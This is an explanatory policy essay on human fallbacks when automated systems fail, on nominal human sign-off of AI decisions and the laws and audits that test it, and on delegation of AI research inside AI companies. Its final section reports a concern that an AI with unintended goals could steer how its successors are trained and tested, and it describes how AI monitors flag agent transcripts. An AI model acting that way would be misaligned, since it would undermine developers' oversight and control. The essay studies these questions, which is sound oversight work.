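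NATS calculated that it could handle 80% of the automatic system's workload by hand if it added about 200 staff during the busiest seven months of each year, at a cost of £10.75 million. The review panel agreed with NATS that this was unjustified on both cost and safety grounds.

The cost argument against a reserve of typists is weaker than it sounds. The panel put the total cost of the failure at roughly £75 million to £100 million, so a reserve that prevented all of it would pay for itself if such a failure happened every seven to nine years. A reserve that prevented 80% would pay for itself if one happened every six or seven years. NATS's previous major outage was in December 2014, less than nine years earlier, although extra typists might not have helped with that one. The safety argument against the reserve is stronger, because NATS expected more mistakes from people typing in hundreds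 of plans an hour, and controllers rely on that information to keep aircraft apart.

Repairing the system sooner would have been cheaper. The engineer who could fully restart it was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS waited more than four hours to ask the manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer found the solution in about 30 minutes. Keeping an engineer of that level on site at all times would have required 102 more staff. NATS doubted that these engineers could keep their expertise, because they would spend their time waiting for faults instead of working on the systems.

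### Hospitals without their computers

Doctors and nurses can work with pen and paper during an outage, but their patients may do worse. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studied attacks on American hospitals with ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays. Patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week, and in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38% among patients already admitted when an attack began, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

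In their working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay linked 74 attacks on 163 hospitals to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and compared the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but outside the local area. Their figures imply that about 3.5% of comparable patients normally died in hospital. At that rate, the published increase is roughly one extra death for every 80 patients who were in hospital when the computers failed.

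The size of this effect is uncertain. In the working paper, the estimated rise was 21% with one comparison group and 36% with another, and the lower estimate was only marginally significant. McGlave and her co-authors found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. But the effect was larger, at 36–55%, in attacks that forced hospitals to turn away ambulances or delay scheduled care, as we would expect if the disruption itself caused the deaths.

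The number of clinicians providing care did not fall compared with other hospitals, but the clinicians had lost tools and information. Outpatient revenue from imaging, for instance, dropped by 44% in the first week. Judging these hospitals by patient volume would be a mistake, and a benefits office could make the same mistake if it counted only how many claims its staff decided in an outage. The office should also recheck a sample of those decisions for errors.

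The attacked hospitals also had help from nearby hospitals, which took nearly all the displaced emergency patients with no detectable increase in deaths among their own patients. The attacked hospitals received 26% fewer patients by ambulance. Nearby hospitals could not have taken the displaced patients if the same fault had stopped every hospital in the area.

### Airport check-in

In September 2025, ransomware disabled check-in and boarding software that Collins Aerospace supplied to several European airports. Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel half of Sunday's departures, DW reported. According to Travel Tomorrow, they cancelled only 50 of 257 that day and 25 of 234 on Saturday, or about 15% over the two days.

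Manual check-in by staff doesn't fully explain the other 85%. Many passengers checked in online, self-service machines still accepted bags, and the airport brought in extra workers. Brussels Airport (2025) credits alternative systems as well as staff. Berlin's airport, which used the same supplier, operated almost all its flights, according to Berlin Brandenburg Airport's *2.5 million people travelled through BER in September* (2025).

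A week after the attack, Brussels Airport was still asking airlines to cancel around 10% of flights and expected normal service only from the second Monday after it, according to The Brussels Times' *No more cancellations expected at Brussels Airport on Monday* (2025). Extra staff and improvised procedures kept most flights going but didn't restore normal service.

### When AI services fail together

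On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Single outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three to go down at once. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, reports that Anthropic's incident lasted nearly three hours from its first status report to the last. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. A routing error at OpenAI lasted 34 minutes, and more errors followed later. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Grok's developer had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, but nobody has confirmed a common cause.

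Cornelißen points out that people using AI to write software couldn't switch to another obvious service, because all three had failed. A second AI supplier is no use as a fallback in that situation. Neither report measures how much work people managed to do by themselves, so the outage is better evidence of how suppliers fail than of how well users cope.

*Beyond Code* (2025) describes how Italian programmers' work on GitHub, a site for sharing code, changed when Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. The quantity and quality of their output did not change significantly overall, although they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and tasks). But ChatGPT was only a few months old, and the programmers had learned their jobs without it. A team that hands whole tasks to an AI agent in 2026 could lose far more in an outage.

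AI can also cause outages in systems that contain no AI. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that IT teams are hurrying to fix security flaws that AI has uncovered, and that some of the fixes have made systems fail. If that continues, institutions will need their fallbacks more often.

### From a tolerable delay to a number of people

Suppose a service receives 1,000 cases an hour and its staff can handle 150 an hour by hand. In an outage, its backlog grows by 850 cases an hour and reaches 8,500 after ten hours. Once the system is working again, new cases continue to arrive, so only spare capacity reduces the backlog. With 20% spare capacity, the service clears 200 old cases an hour and needs 42.5 hours to catch up. More generally,

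recovery time = length of outage × (1 − share handled by hand) ÷ spare capacity,

where spare capacity is a fraction of normal demand.

Managers can also start from the longest delay they will accept, a limit financial regulators already make firms set. If the service can clear 200 backlogged cases an hour, it can catch up within 24 hours of an outage only if the backlog is no more than 24 × 200 = 4,800 cases. If 1,000 cases arrive each hour of a ten-hour outage, staff must handle 5,200 of the 10,000 by hand, or 520 an hour. If a trained person handles five an hour, the service needs 104 people on duty.

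| Trained people on duty | Cases handled by hand each hour | Backlog after 10 hours | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150 | 8,500 | 42.5 hours |
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 40 hours |
| 104 | 520 | 4,800 | 24 hours |
| 160 | 800 | 2,000 | 10 hours |

A service that runs day and night needs about five employees to keep one position filled. Keeping 104 people on duty could therefore require more than 500 employees, unless others can come in quickly.

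Managers can reduce that number in two ways. The first is to decide which cases can't wait. If a fifth are urgent, 40 people can handle those as they arrive while the other 8,000 wait. The second is to have more machine capacity after the outage. If the system could run at twice normal demand, 30 people would be enough to keep the recovery time to 8.5 hours. Renting extra computing power for a few days may be much cheaper than employing another 74 people, but it wouldn't help with urgent cases, or if the institution had switched off its AI because the AI's decisions were wrong.

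The calculation can also be too optimistic, because people often create more work during a disruption. After the UK failure, NATS told the review panel that airlines change more flight plans when trying to avoid delays. If demand rose by 20% during the ten-hour outage, the backlog would be 10,500 cases and take 52.5 hours to clear.

### Building a fallback

1. **Name the people.** Managers should keep a list of who will take over on each shift, with substitutes, and check that everyone on it has recently done the work unaided. They should also name one person to run the response. The UK review found that no single person at NATS had been accountable for managing the incident.
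2. **Give them tools that still work.** Staff need the rules, recent case files, contact details and a way to make payments, all kept outside the system that might fail. They also need to be able to log in. NATS had trouble verifying its engineer's password during the outage.
3. **Set times for asking for help.** For example, staff might have to call the supplier if they haven't found the fault within 30 minutes.
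4. **Hold unannounced drills.** The benefits office could switch off the AI for one region for half a day, without warning the caseworkers. It should block their chatbots as well, since those could fail at the same time. Drills delay some real claims, so the office should exempt urgent payments and choose a quiet day.
5. **Record the recovery.** The useful figures are the time until staff make their first decision, the number of cases they handle each hour, their error rate, and the time they take to clear the backlog.
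6. **Schedule manual work between drills.** Caseworkers who decide some real claims every week will need less time to get going.

The service should revise its plan based on the results. If 30 people were supposed to handle 150 cases an hour but handled only 90, the service needs 50 people to handle 150, or it has to find out what slowed them down.

### How often people have to practise

Several industries have compulsory drills, but many of those drills don't test whether people can do the work without automation.

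| Where | Minimum frequency | Does it test work without the usual system? |
|---|---|---|
| Ships under international safety rules | Emergency steering drill every three months | Yes, the crew has to steer from the compartment that houses the steering gear |
| North American grid operators | Yearly test of losing the main control centre | Partly, because the backup is usually another computerised control room |
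| American hospitals | Two emergency exercises a year | Only if the hospital chooses a computer failure |
| American nuclear plants | Major emergency exercise every two years | Partly, since it mostly tests how staff assess and communicate an emergency |
| Large American airports | Full-scale emergency exercise every three years | Not usually, since most simulate an aircraft accident |

The steering drill is the best model for AI fallback drills because the crew practises the exact task they would have to do in a failure. The grid test is also useful because operators must document how long they take to switch to the backup and then run it for at least two hours.

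American nuclear plants have to report how often staff classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective measures correctly and on time. If the success rate falls below 90%, the regulator increases its scrutiny. Inspectors can compare this rate over time, which they couldn't do with a certificate showing only that a drill took place.

Drills can also expose mundane problems that nobody notices in normal operation. When the UK system failed, the telephone conference NATS used to brief airlines and airports couldn't cope with demand. The panel concluded that realistic testing should have revealed this. In its interim report, the panel had found no sign of a rehearsal involving all the organisations that would have to respond, according to The Independent's *Air traffic control meltdown inquiry highlights ‘lack of pre-planning’* (2024). A report on the 2014 outage had already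 discussed the lack of planning. The panel recommended regular rehearsals because systems and staff change.

No study shows how often an office should practise working without AI. Every three months is a reasonable starting point for the benefits office, since pilots in the 1971 study were significantly worse at remembering procedures after four months without flying. If caseworkers perform as well six months after a drill as they do after three, the office can hold drills less often.

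### A short outage and a permanent return to people

In all these cases, people kept a service going until the system came back. Returning a function to people permanently is a much bigger task.

| | Short outage | Permanent return |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Overtime, and people borrowed from other work | Enough permanent staff for the full caseload |
| Work that can wait | Waits for the system | People have to do it |
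| Training | Current staff use what they already know | New staff have to learn the job |
| Authority | An emergency plan that managers can activate | A budget, new posts, an end to the supplier's contract, and sometimes a change in the law |

Coping with a temporary outage doesn't prove that an institution could give up the system permanently. Brussels Airport could bring in extra staff for a week, but they had other jobs to return to. The attacked hospitals could send patients to their neighbours, which wouldn't work if every hospital had to give up the same system for good. Benefits caseworkers might cope with a month-long outage by deciding only urgent claims, but if they returned to manual work permanently, they would have to decide the rest too.

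The number of people who can teach the job may determine how long a permanent return takes. Suppose the benefits office needs 100 caseworkers to decide every claim by hand, training takes a year, and each competent caseworker can train one newcomer at a time. If nobody leaves, an office that starts with 25 caseworkers has 50 after one year and 100 after two. An office that starts with five has 80 after four years and needs a fifth year to reach 100. Both offices would decide fewer claims in the meantime, because teaching takes up some of the experienced caseworkers' time.

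An institution can fail in an outage and still be able to return to manual work permanently. During its outage, NATS could process only 7.5% of its normal number of flight plans by hand, but it estimated that another 200 staff could have raised this to 80%. With a year or two to hire and train people, an institution might turn a poor fallback into a workable, if expensive, manual service.

To test a permanent return, the benefits office would need a longer trial than a drill. It could give people sole responsibility for a random 5% of claims for a year, which is full-time work for five caseworkers. They would handle both routine and difficult claims within normal working hours, with no AI to clear the backlog afterwards. The office should include some new recruits and record how many months they take to reach the standard of experienced staff, because how quickly it could take back the other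 95% depends on that training time.

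## Enforcing a limit when human approval may be nominal

Suppose a 60% cap applies to the benefits office while its AI decides 95% of claims. To comply honestly, the office would have to have people decide another 35,000 claims a year, which would take 35 full-time caseworkers. Alternatively, a clerk could open each of those claims, glance at the AI's answer and press "approve". At ten seconds a claim, this would take less than three weeks. The office's records would show that people had decided 40% of claims, although the AI had in effect decided nearly all of them.

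Sign-off is nominal when records show human approval but nobody exercised independent judgment. Nominal sign-off is the easiest way around a delegation cap, and it can also undermine a participation threshold.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests or treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

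At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours, about as long as the clerk's approvals. At six minutes each, they would have taken 30,000 hours, which is full-time work for nearly 90 doctors over both months.

Cigna replied that the software was a simple matching tool, not AI, and that it ran after patients had been treated, so nobody was refused care. Both points are relevant, but patients could still have to pay the bill. Many states also require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and a doctor who signs off on a batch of 50 has hardly reviewed each one.

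That May, leaders of a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents, and patients sued in July. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, taking the patient's own history into account. The law sets no minimum time for that decision.

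### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is more than a token gesture. One click by a clerk is not enough, although it would be under a literal reading of the article. The guidelines also say that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

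The regulation has no specific rule on who must prove that a review was genuine, but Articles 5 and 24 require organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. This requirement worked against Uber in April 2023, when it told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The court was not persuaded that the staff's involvement was more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

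In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began when a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, the applicant would have had no remedy, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency could deny having decided anything.

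The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice therefore based its ruling on the score's effect, and a bank employee's involvement at the end of the process did not change the result. But the Court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, so it isn't clear whether the ruling would cover a lender that follows the score in 80% of cases.

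The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be open to effective human oversight. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that the Act requires a capability, whereas a regulator can mostly observe only procedure, such as whether someone received training. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calls procedure a poor proxy. The oversight requirement doesn't apply until December 2027 for most of the sensitive uses, including decisions about jobs and credit.

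### "Primarily" relying on a machine in California

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies to workplace discipline and dismissal from July 2027. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. Employers that rely primarily on one must direct a person to corroborate the result. An employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds misleading or can't corroborate.

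The Act puts much of the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone has shown that a system was used, the employer must demonstrate either that it didn't primarily rely on it or that it met the Act's requirements. (The drafting is untidy. The clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the rest of the Act covers discipline and termination, so an employer might argue that some dismissals fall outside it.)

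An employer can still comply with very little review. The Act doesn't define "primarily", and it lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse system records a worker as idle because a scanner is broken, a manager who checks the idle time from that scanner will confirm the mistake. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature committee analysis, would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", but that phrase is not in the final text.

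Workers may also never find out that a system was involved. Employers must notify a worker only if they primarily relied on a system, so an employer that denies doing so sends no notice. SmarterArticles (2026), in *No Robo Bosses Act*, notes that a previous bill, vetoed in 2025, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems were used to make decisions about them.

California's privacy rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, define human involvement more fully. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a business meets all three conditions, its system falls outside the rules on automated decisions.

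### Colorado's presumption

Colorado, by contrast, presumes that a score or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding. The state's attorney general adopted this presumption on 19 November 2026 in rules for the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or public benefits.

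The employer can rebut the presumption only with evidence. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes an example from the rules in which a hiring manager interviews candidates, reads their work samples and sees their AI scores. That manager can probably rebut the presumption with a record of the review, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't. Relevant evidence includes whether the reviewer had enough time, expertise and authority, and whether the employer made a decision that went against the AI.

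The attorney general's first draft, in August, offered two versions of the test, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption was to rebut, according to Byte Back (2026). Businesses disliked the approach. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption and at least 12 months to comply.

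An employer that fails to rebut the presumption can still legally use AI, but it has to tell rejected candidates what part the AI played, and it may have to offer them a human review in which AI can't assist. Enforcement was on hold in early December, pending a ruling on a legal challenge by the AI company xAI.

| Rule | What the organisation needs to show about its reviewers | Who has to prove it |
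|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | They were meaningfully involved | The organisation, under its general duty to demonstrate compliance |
| California, SB 947 | They corroborated the output, unless the employer did not primarily rely on it | The employer, once someone shows that it used a system |
| Colorado, 2026 rules | They independently reviewed substantial other information | The employer, once a reviewer has seen the output |

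None of these laws caps the share of decisions that AI may make, but a cap would need a similar test to decide which approvals count as human. Colorado's is the best model because the institution holds the logs and employs the reviewers, while an outsider can usually show only that the AI produced an answer. A cap based on it would count a decision as made by AI if the reviewer saw the AI's answer before deciding, unless the institution could prove otherwise.

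A weak test for human review can be worse than none. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026), a survey of American legislation, describes bills under which any human review of a document removes the duty to disclose that AI was used. Even a cursory look would then be enough to avoid disclosure.

### Whether reviewers correct the AI's mistakes

Reviewers who try to do the job properly still miss many errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered, while students with an aid that failed to report those events responded to only 59% of them, although the gauges showed everything they needed.

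Professionals also show automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
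| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well, so an employer that looked only at ordinary results would see no reason to pay for experience. The most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong, but even they got more than half of the cases wrong. Bauer cites a similar study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, which attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

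In these experiments, no patient would suffer from a mistake. The best evidence from real work is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Call workers, who had other information about the families and knew how to use it, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

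Reviewers can also add errors by overruling correct answers. Suppose an AI gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong. Reviewers catch half of those errors but wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions. They remove 100 errors and add 98, so reviewing all 10,000 cases only reduces the total from 200 errors to 198. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI.

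### The argument that oversight rules do harm

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies can make matters worse because they make flawed systems look safe. An agency can adopt such a system on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and the blame for its errors then moves from the agency and the vendor to the employee who approved them.

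SmarterArticles cites two earlier terms for parts of this problem. Ben Wagner's "quasi-automation" is a process in which people merely rubber-stamp the machine's decisions, and Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes how the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system's failure. A formal power to intervene can reveal little about how much oversight people exercise. In 2018 Amazon's lawyer wrote that its warehouse system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". The company answered that supervisors could override the system, but that doesn't tell us how often they did.

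Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. This puts the burden on the agency earlier than Colorado does.

The hotline study is good evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, though it covers one office with experienced staff. A person who hears an appeal may also learn something missing from the system's data, such as that the claimant was in hospital when the form was due. A delegation cap is also meant to keep people in practice, a purpose Green's argument doesn't cover. Caseworkers who decide claims themselves get that practice even if they make slightly more mistakes than the AI.

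None of these replies justifies nominal sign-off, which catches no errors and gives nobody any practice. Green is right to demand evidence, and an institution that can't provide it should record the decisions as the AI's. That would at least remove the false reassurance, and the money spent on nominal sign-off could pay for careful review of a sample of decisions.

### How many reviewers an honest review needs

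An inspector can rule out some claims of human review with simple arithmetic. Suppose an institution sends 10,000 cases a day to reviewers, and a proper review takes six minutes. The reviews then take 1,000 hours a day. If each reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the institution needs at least 167 reviewers.

| Reviewers | Average time for each case |
|---|---|
| 167 | 6 minutes |
| 80 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
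| 20 | 43 seconds |
| 1 | 2 seconds |

If the institution employs 20 reviewers, they have 43 seconds a case, so the inspector can tell from the staff list and the caseload alone that they aren't spending six minutes. At Cigna's reported speed, one person could finish all 10,000 cases in under three and a half hours.

The 20 reviewers could instead give six minutes each to 1,200 cases a day. The institution would then report that people had reviewed 12% of cases and that AI had decided the rest. Those 1,200 cases should include a random sample, since reviewers who see only the cases the AI flags as doubtful will miss its confident errors.

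American law already sets a limit of this kind for people who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* exposed laboratories that rushed the work, and Congress tightened the law the next year. Federal rules now allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours, or 4.8 minutes a slide. Laboratories must also have someone re-examine at least 10% of negative slides. A regulator could set the same two requirements for people who review AI output, after timing competent reviewers on real cases to choose the daily limit.

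### Checks an inspector can run

Enough time doesn't guarantee that reviewers think, so an inspector should combine several checks.

| Check | Warning sign | How to game it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Approvals come faster than anyone could read the file | Leave the file open while doing something else | Log which documents the reviewer opened |
| Override rate | Reviewers overrule the AI far less often than it is wrong | Overrule a few harmless cases to fill a quota | Recheck a sample of the overrides |
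| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | First answers nearly always match the AI, including its mistakes | Enter a placeholder, or ask another AI | Block other AI tools and mark the first answers |
| Seeded errors | Reviewers approve decisions that the inspector knows are wrong | Warn reviewers, choose obvious errors, or reject everything | Have an outsider choose the cases, and count wrong rejections too |

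An inspector can interpret an override rate only with an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a careful recheck of a random sample finds errors in 2% of the AI's answers, while reviewers overrule only 0.1%. Even if every override was correct, the reviewers caught at most a twentieth of the errors. Colorado counts disagreement with the AI as evidence of real review, but a manager can produce that evidence by telling staff to reject one recommendation a week.

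Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is the most direct way to get independent judgment. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so their decisions were more independent but not necessarily better. They took no longer over the task, but the method saves little labour because reviewers have to do the whole case themselves.

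Reviewers may quietly hand that work to another AI. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded model answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A benefits caseworker with a phone could do the same, and the log would show a plausible review time, a full set of opened documents and an answer entered before the caseworker saw the decision of the office's own AI. Seeded errors offer some protection, as long as the second AI misses them.

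### Seeded-error tests

American airports have used seeded errors for more than two decades. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to flag it. The machine then shows that the threat was fictional and records whether the screener caught it. The benefits office could similarly insert wrong decisions into the AI's drafts, for example by leaving out a claimant's disability payment. If a caseworker approved one, the office would stop it before it reached the claimant.

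Suppose a regulator wants to show with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches more than 90% of such errors. By the same calculation as for the benefits office's trial, the reviewer must catch all of 29 seeded errors, because someone who catches exactly 90% has just under a 5% chance of a perfect score. Very good reviewers will often fail this test, since someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of passing, and someone who catches 99% has a 75% chance. If the regulator allows one miss, it needs 46 seeded errors.

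Testing each reviewer this way can take a lot of work. In an ordinary year the benefits office has 320 claims for each of its 25 caseworkers, so 29 seeded errors per caseworker would amount to about one for every 11 claims. Spreading 29 errors across the whole office takes far less work but measures only the average catch rate. The office could do that every quarter and test individuals more heavily if the group missed any.

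A small test can establish little, as the testing of clinical laboratories shows. Under federal rules, a laboratory typically receives five test samples for a given type of analysis three times a year and must get at least four right. A laboratory that gets only 80% of such samples right on average still has a 74% chance of passing each round. Laboratories also know which samples are part of the test. They must treat these like any patient's sample, and a laboratory that deliberately sends them elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate. Similar rules would be useful for AI reviewers, but it is better if reviewers can't tell which items are tests.

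Frequent seeding can make reviewers look better than they would be without it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An institution that seeds errors for one week each year will therefore measure its reviewers at their most alert. If it seeds them all year, the reviewers have a reason to stay alert, and the measured miss rate is closer to the real one.

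The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. Airport screeners can learn the stock of fictional images, but real smugglers may use methods those images don't show. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested searches of passengers as well as bags, so the figure doesn't measure how well screeners read X-rays, but it shows why a good score on inserted images isn't enough. The benefits office should draw its seeded errors from mistakes that its AI, or a similar one, has made, and add some invented by an outside expert.

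### Audits

An institution that tests its own reviewers can plant easy errors or tell staff when to expect them. An outside auditor should therefore choose the cases, arrive unannounced and take the logs directly from the system. The auditor should also interview reviewers without their managers present and watch some of them work.

New York City's experience shows how hard it is to check compliance when institutions decide for themselves whether a rule applies. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish a yearly bias audit of any hiring tool that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rest were breaking the law or had decided that their managers kept enough discretion to fall outside it. In December 2025 the state comptroller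 reported that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible problems.

A regulator can avoid this by making every institution above a certain size report how it uses AI, including those that believe they are exempt. It can then audit a random selection of them.

### Penalties

A penalty deters nominal sign-off only if its expected cost is higher than what the employer saves by skipping a proper review. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper six-minute review costs $5 in wages, an employer who skips it loses money on average once the chance of a penalty is above 1%. But employers save the most by skipping the careful reviews that matter most. Checking whether a dismissal is justified might take four hours and cost $200, and then the chance of a penalty would have to be above 40%.

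The Act lets the state seek punitive damages and legal costs in court, which could total far more than $500. But workers can't bring these cases themselves, according to a legal scholar quoted by SmarterArticles, so enforcement depends heavily on how many cases the state takes on. In Europe, fines for violating Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

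Colorado gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, and the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding and that nobody has defined the phrase. Employers need time to adapt, but a permanent right to fix problems after they are caught would give them little reason to review properly beforehand.

A delegation cap makes another penalty possible. If reviewers fail a seeded-error test, the regulator can count every decision they approved as the AI's. A benefits office that reported 60% delegation would then be at 100%, and would have to hand work back to competent people or stop expanding its use of AI. The regulator wouldn't need to prove that any claimant was harmed.

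### Protecting reviewers who speak up

Reviewers are usually the first to know that their review is nominal. ProPublica's account of Cigna relied on internal documents and former employees. A regulator who looked only at the company's signed rejections would have seen a doctor's name on each.

SB 947 bans retaliation against any employee who alleges a violation or cooperates with an investigation. This should protect a manager told to confirm dismissals without checking them, as well as the workers who lose their jobs. The EU's whistleblower law also covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

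Reviewers may still keep quiet for fear of being blamed for decisions they signed. Khan describes a Californian bill that would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. A regulator could offer similar protection to reviewers who promptly report impossible workloads, without excusing those who ignored an error they had noticed.

Employers can also discourage disagreement without threatening anyone. They might set a quota of 80 cases an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each case whatever the office's written policy requires, or ask for a written explanation of every override but none for an approval. According to Khan, an early version of another Californian bill, on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance targets that push workers to accept an AI's recommendations. An inspector should ask to see such targets along with the logs.

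## Limiting delegation inside AI companies under competition

An AI company that delegates too much may lose track of how it trains and tests its next AI systems. Because it sells those systems to everyone else, including benefits offices, the harm can spread further than when a benefits office delegates too much and puts its own claimants at risk.

AI companies are also delegating unusually fast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) defines "handoff" as the gradual delegation of all AI research and development (R&D) to AI agents, including decisions about safety and release. The handoff would be complete when agents built their successors with no person directing, checking or approving the work. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems and the software that monitors them. They worry that a company could unknowingly hand its research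 to an AI with goals its developers didn't intend, and that this AI could then influence how the company trains and tests later systems.

### What the companies report

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of the code merged at Anthropic (November 2026) | Code added to the company's shared codebase | Who decided what to build |
| AI "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D (August 2026), up from under 1% in February | Work where AI does most of a task from a broad request, while people supervise, correct and approve | How carefully people check before approving |
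| People read about 50 transcripts a week at Anthropic | Records of agents' activity that reach human safety reviewers | Engineers' checks on the agents they run themselves |
| 5.7 agent-workdays for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation (November 2026), up from 3.1 in mid-August | Agents' total running time, in eight-hour days | How much useful work the agents did |

The share of code written by Claude is a poor guide to how much practice engineers have lost. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined this share as the percentage of lines merged into production that the company could attribute to Claude, which was over 80% in May 2026. The typical engineer was then merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. A fifth of that is 1.6 times the 2024 amount, so Claude's share could have reached 80% without engineers writing any less themselves. Some clearly do write less,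 since one employee reported writing no code for about five months.

The 26% figure is more informative. "Leads" corresponds to a score of 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, and Anthropic found no part of its R&D where Claude worked fully autonomously. Pistillo and colleagues claim in their summary that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI. The 26% figure doesn't show that, and they find in their detailed account that people still make the most consequential decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that people set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Even so, the AI-led share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. A speed limit of 10 points a year would have allowed a rise of five points in that time.

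Anthropic could have people read many more transcripts from its most-used internal platform, though not all of them. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts there a week, or one or two in every thousand. From this, Pistillo and colleagues infer a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people read at most one in a million. At five minutes each, reading 50 million transcripts would take about 140,000 people working 30 hours a week. Reading every flagged transcript would take about 280 people, while reading 50, or one in a million, takes one person about four hours.

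### How an average can hide a fully delegated project

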